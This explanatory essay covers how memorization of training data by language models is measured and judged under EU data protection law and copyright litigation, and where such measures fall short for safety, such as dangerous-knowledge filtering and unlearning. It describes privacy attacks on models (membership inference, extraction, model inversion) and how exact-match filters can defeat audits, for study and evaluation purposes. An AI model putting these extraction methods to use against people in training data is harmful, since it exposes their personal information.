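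The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Whether information is anonymous depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, by the organisation that holds the data or by anyone else. The GDPR therefore applies to a model only if somebody could, with realistic effort, use it to learn something about a person in the training data. Whoever develops or runs such a model needs a legal basis for doing so and must respect that person's rights.

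### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) at Ireland's request. The opinion concludes that trained models are not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original. Models designed to provide personal data, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous. For all other models, the authorities must decide case by case.

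A model is anonymous only if, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used, two things are insignificant for every person whose data went into training:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

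(The EDPB uses "extraction" mainly for getting data out of the model itself with little or no prompting. Most of what researchers call extraction belongs under the second point.)

The test applies to every person, so an average reproduction rate has little bearing on it. A developer who shows that a model reproduces only 1% of its training data has not shown that the model protects the people whose data is in that 1%. The EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data that someone infers from the model, which no test for matching text would find.

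The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for its "insignificant" standard. Data protection authorities should consider how much time and money an attacker would need, what technology is available and who has access to the model. They may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

The EDPB lists several kinds of attack that a developer might test:

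- membership inference, which means finding out whether a certain record was in the training set;
- attribute inference, which means deducing an unknown fact about a person from known ones;
- regurgitation of training data;
- model inversion, which means working back from outputs to likely inputs, such as a face;
- reconstruction of training records;
- exfiltration, which means taking data out of the model.

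Of the attacks that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists for testing models, only regurgitation closely resembles the tests in copyright cases. The Board adds that when a model withstands known attacks, this is evidence only that it resists those attacks.

Besides test results, authorities should examine how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and who tested the model, when and how. They should also examine the ratio of training data to parameters, though this ratio has the same weakness as the capacity estimates in compression research.

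Under data protection law, gaps in the evidence count against the developer, because an authority that cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. In a copyright case, the claimant normally has to prove copying, so a missing test tends to help the defendant. Developers also have a strong reason to seek a finding of anonymity. In the EDPB's view, the GDPR does not apply to the later use of a truly anonymous model, even if the training was unlawful, as long as that use involves no personal data.

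### Hamburg's argument from tokens

In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded that large language models store no personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) bases this conclusion partly on how models process text. They split a name such as "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone, and learn how such fragments relate to each other. If "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"), this is a pattern in the language rather than a fact about Mia Müller. By contrast, IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, single out a particular device or car.

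This argument would also imply, wrongly, that a text file containing "Mia Müller" holds no personal data, because no single character identifies her, and that Llama 3.1 70B cannot contain *Harry Potter*. The information is in the sequence, and a model's probability for "ller" depends on all the preceding text. That text may include Mia's street and employer, so the probability can encode facts about her as well as German spelling.

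The Hamburg authority's other argument is better, because the law does make effort relevant. The authority points out that attacks on models require expertise, that attackers usually cannot check their results without the training data, and that bypassing a developer's protections may be illegal in Germany. But the effort varies from model to model. Researchers extracted a person's name, address and phone number from GPT-2 in 2020, and someone who obtains a phone number can check it by dialling. The argument could justify calling a particular model anonymous at a particular time, but not a general rule that no language model stores personal data.

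The Hamburg authority accepts that a chatbot's answers may contain personal data, and that people can ask for access to that data or for its correction or erasure. In its view, they cannot make the same requests about the model itself, so a provider could satisfy an erasure request by filtering the chatbot's answers. Under the EDPB's approach, the information in the weights may also matter.

Hamburg's general rule is a weak basis for a developer's compliance plans. The HmbBfDI presented its paper as a contribution to debate, and the EDPB expects national authorities to take "utmost account" of its own opinion. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, word for word and in substance.

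### The French procedure

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turned the EDPB's test into a procedure for developers. It first published the guidance on 22 July 2025, according to Bouguettaya's *France*. The English version is *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026).

A developer starts by looking for signs that the model may have retained personal data. These include names or exact birth dates in the training set, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal records. Checking for both rare and duplicated records is sensible because rare records tend to have high counterfactual memorization scores, while duplicated text is easier to extract. A developer who checked for only one would miss many people at risk. The absence of these signs does not prove that a model is anonymous.

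In most cases, the next step is to attack the model, starting with the easiest methods. The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that takes a language model trained on public text and trains it further on medical reports in which pseudonyms replace the patients' identifying details. Simple queries then extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital may stop testing there, but it must then assume that the medical reports are equally easy to extract. Or it may try more difficult attacks to test whether the reports are better protected.

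A product built on a model that isn't anonymous may still fall outside the GDPR if the provider makes it impossible for users to reach or recover the model by reasonably likely means, and shows by testing that the remaining risk is insignificant. Restricting access and modifying outputs can help. A company cannot meet these conditions for a model whose weights it publishes.

The CNIL also says providers should recheck their analysis regularly as extraction methods improve. If an unforeseeable advance later makes extraction possible, a provider that tested its model properly and responds properly may not be at fault, although in serious cases the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model. Lemley and Cooper's copyright test leaves open how to treat such advances.

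### The definition of personal data has not changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that, under the proposal, information would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. That could have made it easier to argue that a model's weights are not personal data for a company that cannot identify anyone from them.

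The EU had not adopted this change by early December 2026. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White reports that they kept the existing definition. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament agrees on its own position, which Rudl expects in February. On 17 November, a headline on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned.

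The interpretation of the current definition may change sooner. The public consultation on the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) closed on 30 October. As Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'*, under the draft the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people. If authorities applied this to models, the same weights might be personal data for one company but not for another.

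### Was this record in the training set?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. A simple attack checks how well the model predicts the record, since models tend to do better on data they were trained on. Stronger attacks compare the result with results from other models, some trained on the record and some not.

Whether someone's record was in the training data can itself be personal information. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns that the neighbour has the disease. The CNIL gives the example of a model that recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few households in the training data own a certain appliance, the model may be noticeably more confident about those households, which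 reveals that their data was used. Learning that a public web page was in the training data usually reveals much less.

The HmbBfDI objects that membership inference shows what a developer used for training, not what the model stores. An attack can indeed succeed without recovering any text, because the attacker already has the record. But the EDPB's test concerns what someone can learn about a person from the model, and that may include whether the person's data was used for training.

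Researchers measure a membership inference attack by its true-positive rate, the share of training records it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of other records it wrongly flags. Suppose these rates are 5% and 0.1%. The attack misses most training records, but a positive result multiplies the odds that a record was in the training data by 50. An attack that was right 60% of the time on average might never give a confident answer about anyone, even though it might sound more worrying.

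One record among billions usually leaves only a faint trace in a large language model, and near-duplicates make it unclear what it means for a record to be in the training data. The false-positive rate of a membership inference attack is also hard to establish without comparable records that the model hasn't seen. The EDPB cites a 2024 paper by Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*.

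### A limit on one record's influence

Differential privacy limits a record's influence in advance, during training, instead of testing a finished model. A common method caps each record's effect on every training step and adds random noise. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

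If δ is zero, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. A small positive δ allows slight violations of this limit.

The inequality also limits counterfactual memorization, which compares models trained with and without a record. For any performance measure between 0 and 1,

counterfactual score ≤ (e^ε − 1) × average performance without the record + δ

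This follows from subtracting the performance without the record from both sides. In the earlier example of the family's website, accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.60 when the post was in the training data, a factor of 12. If δ is negligible, the training procedure must have an ε of at least ln 12, or about 2.5.

An attack therefore gives a lower bound on ε, and a guarantee gives an upper bound. The attack with rates of 5% and 0.1% shows that ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9, again if δ is negligible. If the developer has proved that ε is at most 8, the true value is between the two, and the law does not specify which values are low enough. Many developers have no such proof, since differential privacy tends to reduce accuracy. The guarantee is also a property of the training procedure, so nobody can determine it from the finished weights.

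### A telephone number that appears once

Suppose a model's training data includes a tennis club newsletter that gives the treasurer's ten-digit phone number, which appears nowhere else in the data. When a user asks for the number, the model gives it correctly in one run out of five.

The treasurer's phone number takes up at most ten tokens, even if the tokenizer splits it into single digits. The usual copyright test requires 50, so it would count the number only if the model also reproduced at least 40 tokens of the surrounding newsletter. If each of those has a probability of one half, the whole passage appears in about one run out of five trillion. The test would therefore miss the number, although the privacy harm is complete once the number appears, because anyone can then call the treasurer.

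The 50-token convention is meant to rule out coincidence, but a phone number can do that with much less text. A random guess at ten digits has a one in 10 billion chance of being right, so a success rate of one in five cannot be luck. A tester can confirm this by asking for the numbers of people whose details were not in the training data. The comparison should allow for any predictable part of a number, such as the area code.

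Differential privacy would have protected the treasurer's number, but the same guarantee can be strong against one kind of harm and useless against another. The table shows the limits that three values of ε impose when δ is negligible and no other record reveals anything about the number:

| ε | Highest chance of producing the number | Highest true-positive rate for membership inference at 0.1% false positives |
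|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1 in 9 billion | 0.11% |
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 billion | 0.27% |
| 8 | 1 in 3.4 million | No useful limit |

At ε = 8, a user would need more than two million attempts for an even chance of getting the number, but an attacker might still tell that the newsletter was in the training data. An authority could reasonably call the risk insignificant if it considers only extraction, but it could not conclude this from the guarantee alone if it also considers membership.

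The limits also depend on what counts as one record. If five pages list the treasurer's number and the developer treats each page as a separate record, the factor for all five together is e^(5ε). At ε = 8 this is e⁴⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. To protect people whose details appear in many places, the developer would have to group the data by person, which is difficult with text from the web.

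### The code of practice on infringing outputs

European AI rules also deal with memorization through copyright. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they meet this and other duties. One measure in its copyright chapter addresses the risk that a product built on a model will generate infringing output.

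Under this measure, signatories commit to using appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from generating outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing manner. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, if they release a model under an open-source licence, alert users to the prohibition in the documentation. Both commitments apply whether the signatory builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company.

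Earlier drafts said more about the model itself. The first, from November 2024, encouraged providers to avoid overfitting (fitting a model too closely to its training data) and to make their customers promise to prevent repeated output identical or recognisably similar to protected works. The third draft, from March 2025, mentioned memorization directly and would have had providers make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model memorizes protected content to such an extent that it repeatedly produces infringing outputs.

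The final text does not mention memorization or overfitting. The model's provider still has a duty, but it concerns outputs. A provider may meet this commitment even if its model retains a novel, as long as the safeguards reliably keep the text out of the model's outputs. The final wording is stricter in another respect, because it no longer refers to repeated infringement, so a single infringing output could raise the question of whether the safeguards were adequate. Like the EDPB, the drafters set no minimum length or tolerated rate.

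A signatory could comply with the code by using a filter and still be liable under the Munich court's reasoning. Providers that publish their weights cannot rely on a filter, because users can remove it, so they can reliably prevent infringing outputs only by reducing what the model memorizes. Every provider would have been asked to do roughly the same under the third draft.

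## How legal use changes which measurements are made

None of the statutes, rulings and regulators' opinions described so far prescribes how researchers should measure memorization. If legal demand favours bright lines in research, it must do so by influencing the choices of researchers who define measures, experts who present them in court, and developers who report on their own models. Courts and litigants would have to prefer certain measures, and researchers or developers would have to change their work in response. Evidence that courts and litigants have such preferences is much easier to find than evidence that researchers or developers have responded to them.

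### Measures borrowed from security research

Most of the tests that lawyers cite come from research on privacy and security. Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead several of those studies, found that both sides in copyright cases were citing them. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), he warns lawyers that the purpose of the studies shaped their results. The researchers looked for personal information, such as credit card numbers, rather than creative text, such as poems, because they were studying what an attacker would want. They chose prompts to bring out the worst case and reported lower bounds, counting only the memorization they could prove.

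Carlini's team checked 1,800 candidate passages from GPT-2 by hand and found 600 that the model had memorized. They stopped there because a longer list would have added little to their argument about privacy, so the figure is a lower bound on how much GPT-2 memorized. Some people have since wrongly cited it as evidence that current models memorize only 600 examples out of several billion.

A later study of Stable Diffusion found 109 copies or near copies of training images. One legal filing compared this with the 175 million images generated, which gives a rate of about one in 1.6 million. But the researchers had generated 500 images for each of 350,000 training images, and Carlini considers 350,000 the correct figure for comparison, which gives about one in 3,200. Even that rate is of little use for judging how often the model copies art, because the team counted a match only if the pixels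 were almost identical. Carlini writes that a team interested in copyright might have used a very different method and found a much higher rate.

The same extraction can also be more useful for privacy research than for a copyright claim. Most of the text that Carlini and others recovered from ChatGPT was boilerplate that appears all over the web. That was enough to show a privacy risk, because a model that repeats boilerplate could also repeat medical records if a hospital trained it on them. It is of little use to a copyright claimant, because boilerplate contains hardly any protected expression.

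So litigants largely chose from existing measures. Judges have been more cautious. In *Doe v. GitHub*, the programmers cited the finding by Carlini and colleagues that larger models memorize more. The judge was unpersuaded, partly because the study did not concern the programmers' code or focus on Copilot. In a case that artists brought against Stability AI and the website DeviantArt, the judge refused to let the low count of 109 defeat the artists' claims at an early stage. Carlini thinks both courts understood the limits of the research. Neither judge adopted a researcher's threshold as a legal rule, though two decisions are too few to generalize from.

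*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* argues, citing Carlini's essay, that researchers should stop using extraction attacks as a proxy for infringement and instead assess outputs by legal criteria. If researchers took that advice, they would move away from exact matching, because the legal criterion of substantial similarity covers far more than identical text.

### Measures designed for copyright disputes

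Carlini advises lawyers to collect their own evidence or to look for research that starts from the legal problem. Some research of this kind now exists. Cooper's *What Copyright Can Learn From Memorization Measurements of Language Models*, presented at a workshop in July 2025, argues that the standard tests do not fit copyright litigation. These tests usually report an average rate of greedy extraction over a whole dataset, while lawsuits concern particular works. A paper of the same title by Lemley, Cooper and colleagues (2026) is due to appear in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

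The study of 200 books came out of this concern. Cooper and colleagues state that they developed their procedure because earlier research did not measure what matters most to an infringement claim. They also chose books from Books3, which was already the subject of litigation. This is a documented effect of legal use on measurement. Lemley and Cooper report that the work on Llama models took more than a year of processor time and covered about 0.1% of Books3. A small random sample of passages would have been enough to estimate an average.

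The older test gives a yes or no for each passage, whereas the books study gives a probability and leaves the legal threshold open, so the change did not favour a bright line. Later work by members of the same team also counted near copies, added matched comparisons and set a limit on the number of attempts. Each addition makes the result more informative and leaves a court with another number to choose.

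Cooper and colleagues address the courts directly in the ethics statement of *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They observe that litigants now frequently cite memorization research, sometimes for claims the evidence cannot support, and they hope to help courts evaluate expert testimony.

The paper has a scientific motive as well as this stated legal one. Some researchers were counting short matches that prove little, while others were dismissing extraction as evidence altogether, and a matched comparison addresses both problems. The preference for very few false positives also has a scientific source, since Cooper and colleagues trace it partly to a 2022 study of membership inference, a type of privacy attack. They might well have developed the same test without any lawsuits, although perhaps later or with less attention to books.

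### Why a known error rate helps in court

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's testimony. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case.

The Supreme Court explained how to judge reliability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which concerned a claim that a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. It suggested several questions:

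- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it, and has someone published it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how experts apply it?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

Judges may weigh these questions as they see fit and add others. The evidence must also fit the dispute. In a case about one novel, for example, an average memorization rate for the whole training set does not help, even if it was measured soundly.

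The error rate of a memorization test can determine what its result means. Suppose an expert tests 10,000 passages from a novel and reports 40 as memorized. If the test wrongly flags 0.1% of unseen passages, it would likely produce about ten false reports, well below 40. If it wrongly flags 1%, it would likely produce about 100, so the 40 are no evidence of memorization. The expert can't tell which case applies without running the test on unseen text, and the opposing lawyer will presumably ask about the error rate.

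These rules favour different measures. Discoverable extraction with 50 tokens does well on standards and acceptance because many laboratories run it in nearly the same way. A matched comparison does better on the error rate, but the version with a certified rate needs a large sample of comparable unseen passages. The version for a single book fits a copyright case more closely but has no certified rate, so an expert may have to give up some statistical certainty to answer the question in dispute.

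Admissibility rules may encourage researchers to publish error rates, and the ethics statement shows that at least one team had expert testimony in mind. But there is no sign yet that the rules have decided a dispute over memorization. None of the American rulings discussed earlier depended on a test's error rate, and the Munich judges simply compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers.

### Litigants as readers

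*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the most direct account of legal pressure on research. In the month before Cooper wrote it, plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had been asking about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study by Liu and colleagues that counts five-word matches, because they wanted to cite it in current and future lawsuits. Cooper had privately sent the study's lead author some objections in March 2026, before it came out, and then let the matter drop. The plaintiffs' interest persuaded Cooper to publish them.

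Cooper's criticism may have improved the evidence. Cooper complained that the study did not show how much of its coverage came from short matches. The current version does, though Liu and colleagues might have added the figures anyway.

Cooper also objected that the study left out its costs, which security researchers normally report when they test commercial products. Cooper estimated that running one of the three models on 81 books cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book. Security researchers want this number because it shows whether an attack is practical, and a court considering market harm can also use it to judge whether anyone would extract a book instead of buying it.

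Cooper's writing for litigants is some evidence of a pull towards simple rules. In the technical paper on matched comparisons, Cooper and co-workers show that no fixed length is right for every text and prompt. In the note prompted by the plaintiffs' questions, Cooper gives a single number, calling 50 tokens, or about 37 words, the "field standard". Cooper also calls for control tests on unseen books, but a lawyer looking for proof of general acceptance will find the number easier to quote than the controls, and an author whose claim rests on a shorter match will have more trouble defending it.

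Cooper also reports that a growing share of research in this area comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits, and regards disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest as the bare minimum. Lemley, for example, discloses past work for defendants in AI copyright cases, which lets readers check Lemley and Cooper's argument for signs of partiality. The result is mixed for those defendants, because Lemley and Cooper conclude that some models contain copies of some works but leave open whether those copies infringe.

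A conflict of interest can affect a measurement without any dishonesty, because many choices are defensible. An author's expert can use long prompts, allow thousands of attempts and count near copies, while the developer's expert can use short prompts and greedy decoding and count only exact matches. Both can cite published work for every step. This is a good argument for making the parties agree on a procedure before anyone runs it, and to that extent litigation gives researchers a legitimate reason to want fixed rules.

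It is unknown how much financial interests have affected results. Cooper offers an impression of the field without counting papers, and nobody appears to have compared the findings of researchers who work for litigants with those of other researchers. Cooper also has a professional interest in the dispute, because Cooper's own papers have used the standard defended in the note, although two senior colleagues checked the criticism before publication.

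Cooper ends by announcing a step back from new work on copyright and AI, because correcting misconceptions takes so much time and the atmosphere has become unpleasant. Cooper co-wrote the studies of whole books, near copies and matched comparisons, so people who need those methods in court may have to wait longer for improvements. It is unclear whether litigation has driven away other researchers.

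### What developers report about their own models

Developers have published memorization rates alongside some of their models. Lemley and Cooper list the 2024 reports on Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 and on Meta's Llama 3 among the work that relied on greedy decoding. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 defines exact memorization as token-for-token reproduction and approximate memorization as a match within a 10% edit distance. For a 50-token passage, that would allow five edits, the same tolerance that Cooper and colleagues later used for near copies of books.

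In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues gave good scientific reasons for counting near copies. The Gemma 3 report dates from March 2025, before the rulings in *Kadrey*, *Bartz*, Munich and London. Developers can also count near copies while using greedy decoding, because greedy decoding is a way of generating the text and the tolerance is a way of comparing it with the original. For these reasons, this should not be read as a move from exact to approximate measures under legal pressure.

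If copyright litigation had strongly influenced these reports, we might expect them to give results for particular books or newspapers, since courts ask about those. The usual discoverable extraction rate is an average, which helps developers compare a model with its predecessor but tells a novelist almost nothing about their own book. But a developer facing a lawsuit has a reason not to publish which novels its model can reproduce.

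It is harder to say whether reporting has become more or less common since 2024, because one report from 2025 cannot establish a trend. A proper comparison would have to count releases by year and separate companies facing lawsuits from the rest.

Litigation may discourage developers from measuring memorization internally, though no public evidence shows that any developer has cancelled, avoided or hidden a measurement for this reason. The music publishers suing Anthropic have quoted an internal report about how much its models memorize, and the Munich court held OpenAI at least negligent partly because the company had long known about the risk. A cautious lawyer might conclude that not measuring is safer. Data protection law gives developers a reason to measure, because an authority may hold missing tests against them.

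Lawsuits have prompted some measurements of ordinary use that academic research lacked. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for copied articles. Lemley and Cooper write that the frequency of unintentional regurgitation is poorly understood, and they know of only two partial exceptions, both in limited and controlled settings. Outsiders cannot easily repeat OpenAI's search because the conversations are private. A company also has more reason to publicise a low rate than a high one.

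### Filters that block exact matches

Developers can also respond to legal risk by changing the product. GitHub's Copilot has a filter to block suggestions that match public code, and Anthropic and OpenAI have used filters to keep copied text from reaching users. According to Lemley and Cooper, companies differ widely in whether and how they build such safeguards.

A basic match filter, like the one Ippolito and colleagues built, looks up each new run of tokens in an index and makes the model choose another token if it finds a match. A product can also stop the answer altogether. Each lookup is quick, even with millions of books in the index.

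Near copies are harder to filter than exact ones. A filter cannot store every variant because there are too many. It can look for shorter shared runs of text and then compare the surrounding text, but this takes longer and will block more innocent quotations and stock phrases. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to prefer exact matching even if no lawyer has asked for it. Copilot already had its filter in 2022, too early to be a response to any ruling on generative AI.

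An exact test can become worthless when the developer filters outputs using the same rule as the auditor. Suppose a company blocks every run of 50 tokens that matches a protected book, and an auditor then checks whether the product ever outputs 50 matching tokens. The product will pass whatever its weights contain, so the auditor learns only that the filter is on. A copy with one word changed in every paragraph may still get through. A bright line can distort measurement in this way even if no researcher changes a definition.

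It is hard to establish whether this is happening in practice, because companies have little reason to publish how close a match must be to trigger a filter. Publishing the threshold would help people evade the filter. The altered code that Copilot produced with its filter on shows that such a gap can exist, but not that GitHub chose the rule to satisfy a legal test.

### Would researchers have chosen exact matching anyway?

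Exact matching has scientific advantages that could explain its popularity even without legal pressure. Two laboratories using the same model, text and settings should get the same result, and neither has to justify how close a near match must be to count. Requiring a long match also produces very few false positives on ordinary text such as Wikipedia. The 50-token convention was in use before the copyright suits.

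Developers do not report counterfactual scores because these require training many models. But a developer has its model's weights, so it can run probabilistic extraction with no more compute than a greedy test. If developers keep reporting only greedy results, the likelier reasons are habit, comparability with older models and the convenience of a yes-or-no answer. Courts value that convenience too, so the persistence of greedy tests does not by itself show whether the reason is legal or practical.

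The lengths of the passages that models reproduce could provide better evidence. If developers have treated the 50-token figure in Judge Chhabria's *Kadrey* ruling of June 2025 as a safe harbour, the longest exact matches from their newer products should cluster just below 50 tokens, while near copies continue well beyond that length. Older products, and models from developers with little to fear from copyright suits, should show no such cluster. If exact matching is popular only because it is good science, the newer products should not show one either.

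Comparing papers about copyright with papers about privacy from the same years would also help. If selection by the courts affects which measurements are made, fixed, exact thresholds should be more common in the copyright papers. So far, the researchers closest to the litigation have mostly gone the other way, towards probabilities and near copies. The main exception is the compression ratio of Schwarzschild and colleagues, who chose to count tokens partly because people without technical training would find it intuitive. A handful of prominent papers is too small a sample to settle the matter, so someone would have to classify the whole literature.

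The strongest evidence that the law changes what developers measure would be if an appeals court specified how close a match must be and developers soon began to report that measure, although no new study recommended it. The higher regional court in Munich will have an opportunity to specify this, because the lower court did not say how many words have to match when it found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics.

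## What the favoured measures miss for safety

The tests that litigants cite compare a model's output with a particular text. That suits a novelist who wants to know whether a model can reproduce their book, but safety researchers are often concerned with information that does harm in any wording. If they judged models by matching text, they could mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one. The problem takes a different form for each of three kinds of stored information:

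| Stored information | What a safety test must measure | What an exact-match test reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Whether the model can use the knowledge, in any wording | Whether the model recites a particular document |
| Content that developers tried to remove | Whether anyone can still get the content, however they ask | Whether the tested prompts still produce the original wording |
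| Test questions that leaked into training | Whether training on the questions, or on equivalent ones, raised the score | Whether the training data contain the questions word for word |

### Dangerous technical knowledge

A language model can learn a fact without memorizing any sentence that states it, because the fact usually appears in many documents in different words. A model might therefore answer every question about a hazardous paper without reproducing any of its text. An exact-match test would rate that model as a lower risk than one that recites the paper's abstract but cannot apply it.

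Some subtler measures of memorization also miss dangerous capabilities. If a model worked out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry, and a capable reference model could do the same, the method of Morris and colleagues would count none of it as memorization. That is correct for their purpose, but the procedure is equally dangerous whether the model memorized it or worked it out.

Safety researchers therefore test what models know by asking them questions. A common test is WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so the score is a proxy for knowledge too dangerous to publish in a test. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

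O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used WMDP-Bio to test whether developers can keep such knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights, one on unfiltered data and others on data without documents that seemed related to the subject. The stricter filter removed 8–9% of all documents. This comparison applies counterfactual memorization to a whole topic instead of one page, which avoids the problem of the famous lyric, where other copies make up for the missing one.

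The team first had to repair the test. Always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46%, and three other models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answers and not the questions. O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly:

| Training data | All questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
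| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Milder filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the remaining questions, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. In a harder version of the test, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge. To check whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

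Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and measured how well they predicted medical articles, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote their own answers. Filtering out individual medical tokens worked much better than filtering out whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and after token filtering their written answers were about a tenth as correct.

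The third study concerns protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences rather than human language. Researchers worry that people could misuse them to design pathogens. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted other viral proteins that did not closely resemble that data. An extraction test, by contrast, needs a passage that the model did see. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models.

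The effect did not last, and restoring the lost performance cost only about $80 in computing even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than $100 for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. These sums leave out the cost of expertise and suitable data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the greater obstacle. Still, a low score at release is weak assurance about a model that anyone can modify.

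None of these three studies relies on matching text, so there is no sign that legal preferences have distorted research on dangerous knowledge. The measurements have other weaknesses. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack, and a filter that works for medicine may not work as well for weapons.

### Content that developers tried to remove

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Developers may want a model to unlearn a pirated novel, a person's medical record or a dangerous paper.

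*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) helps to explain why this is hard. Huang and colleagues took partly trained Pythia models and continued training them, once on the usual data and once with some new passages mixed in. The models trained on the new passages memorized many of them, but the models that had never seen the passages could already predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens. For many of the other memorized tokens, the memorizing models relied partly on calculations they also used for ordinary text. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorized text is entangled with a model's general ability, so developers will find it very difficult to remove the text without damaging that ability.

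They then tested three removal methods on 50-token passages that a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, had memorized. After two of the methods, the model still reproduced 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts. With a wider range of prompts, the share rose to 56%. The third method was more effective, but it often made the model repeat itself.

In this experiment, an exact-match test found the surviving text once the researchers varied the prompts. The original test had failed because it used too few prompts, and a looser definition of a match would not have fixed that. However, no exact-match test can find content that a model has kept only in paraphrase, and Huang and colleagues warn that focusing on verbatim text may miss it.

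*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that researchers often combine. One is removal of certain data's influence on the weights, and the other is suppression of certain content in the output. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. A developer can remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman by training a new model without them, but the new model may still draw something that looks like Spiderman. A filter can also keep Spiderman out of the output without changing the weights.

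Removing data also requires knowing which data to remove. A developer can identify one paper on virus design and, at great expense, train a new model without it. But nobody can list all the data from which a model might learn how to make a toxic molecule, because that knowledge may come from a combination of harmless documents.

Among the areas of research that matter for safety, the law has most clearly influenced unlearning. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers took up unlearning partly as a way to comply with the GDPR's right to erasure, and their "gold standard" became a model retrained without the person's data. That standard makes sense for someone who wants a record deleted, but it works poorly for a government that wants a model not to know something. The measure favoured by data protection law was therefore a comparison between models, which has nothing to do with exact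 matching.

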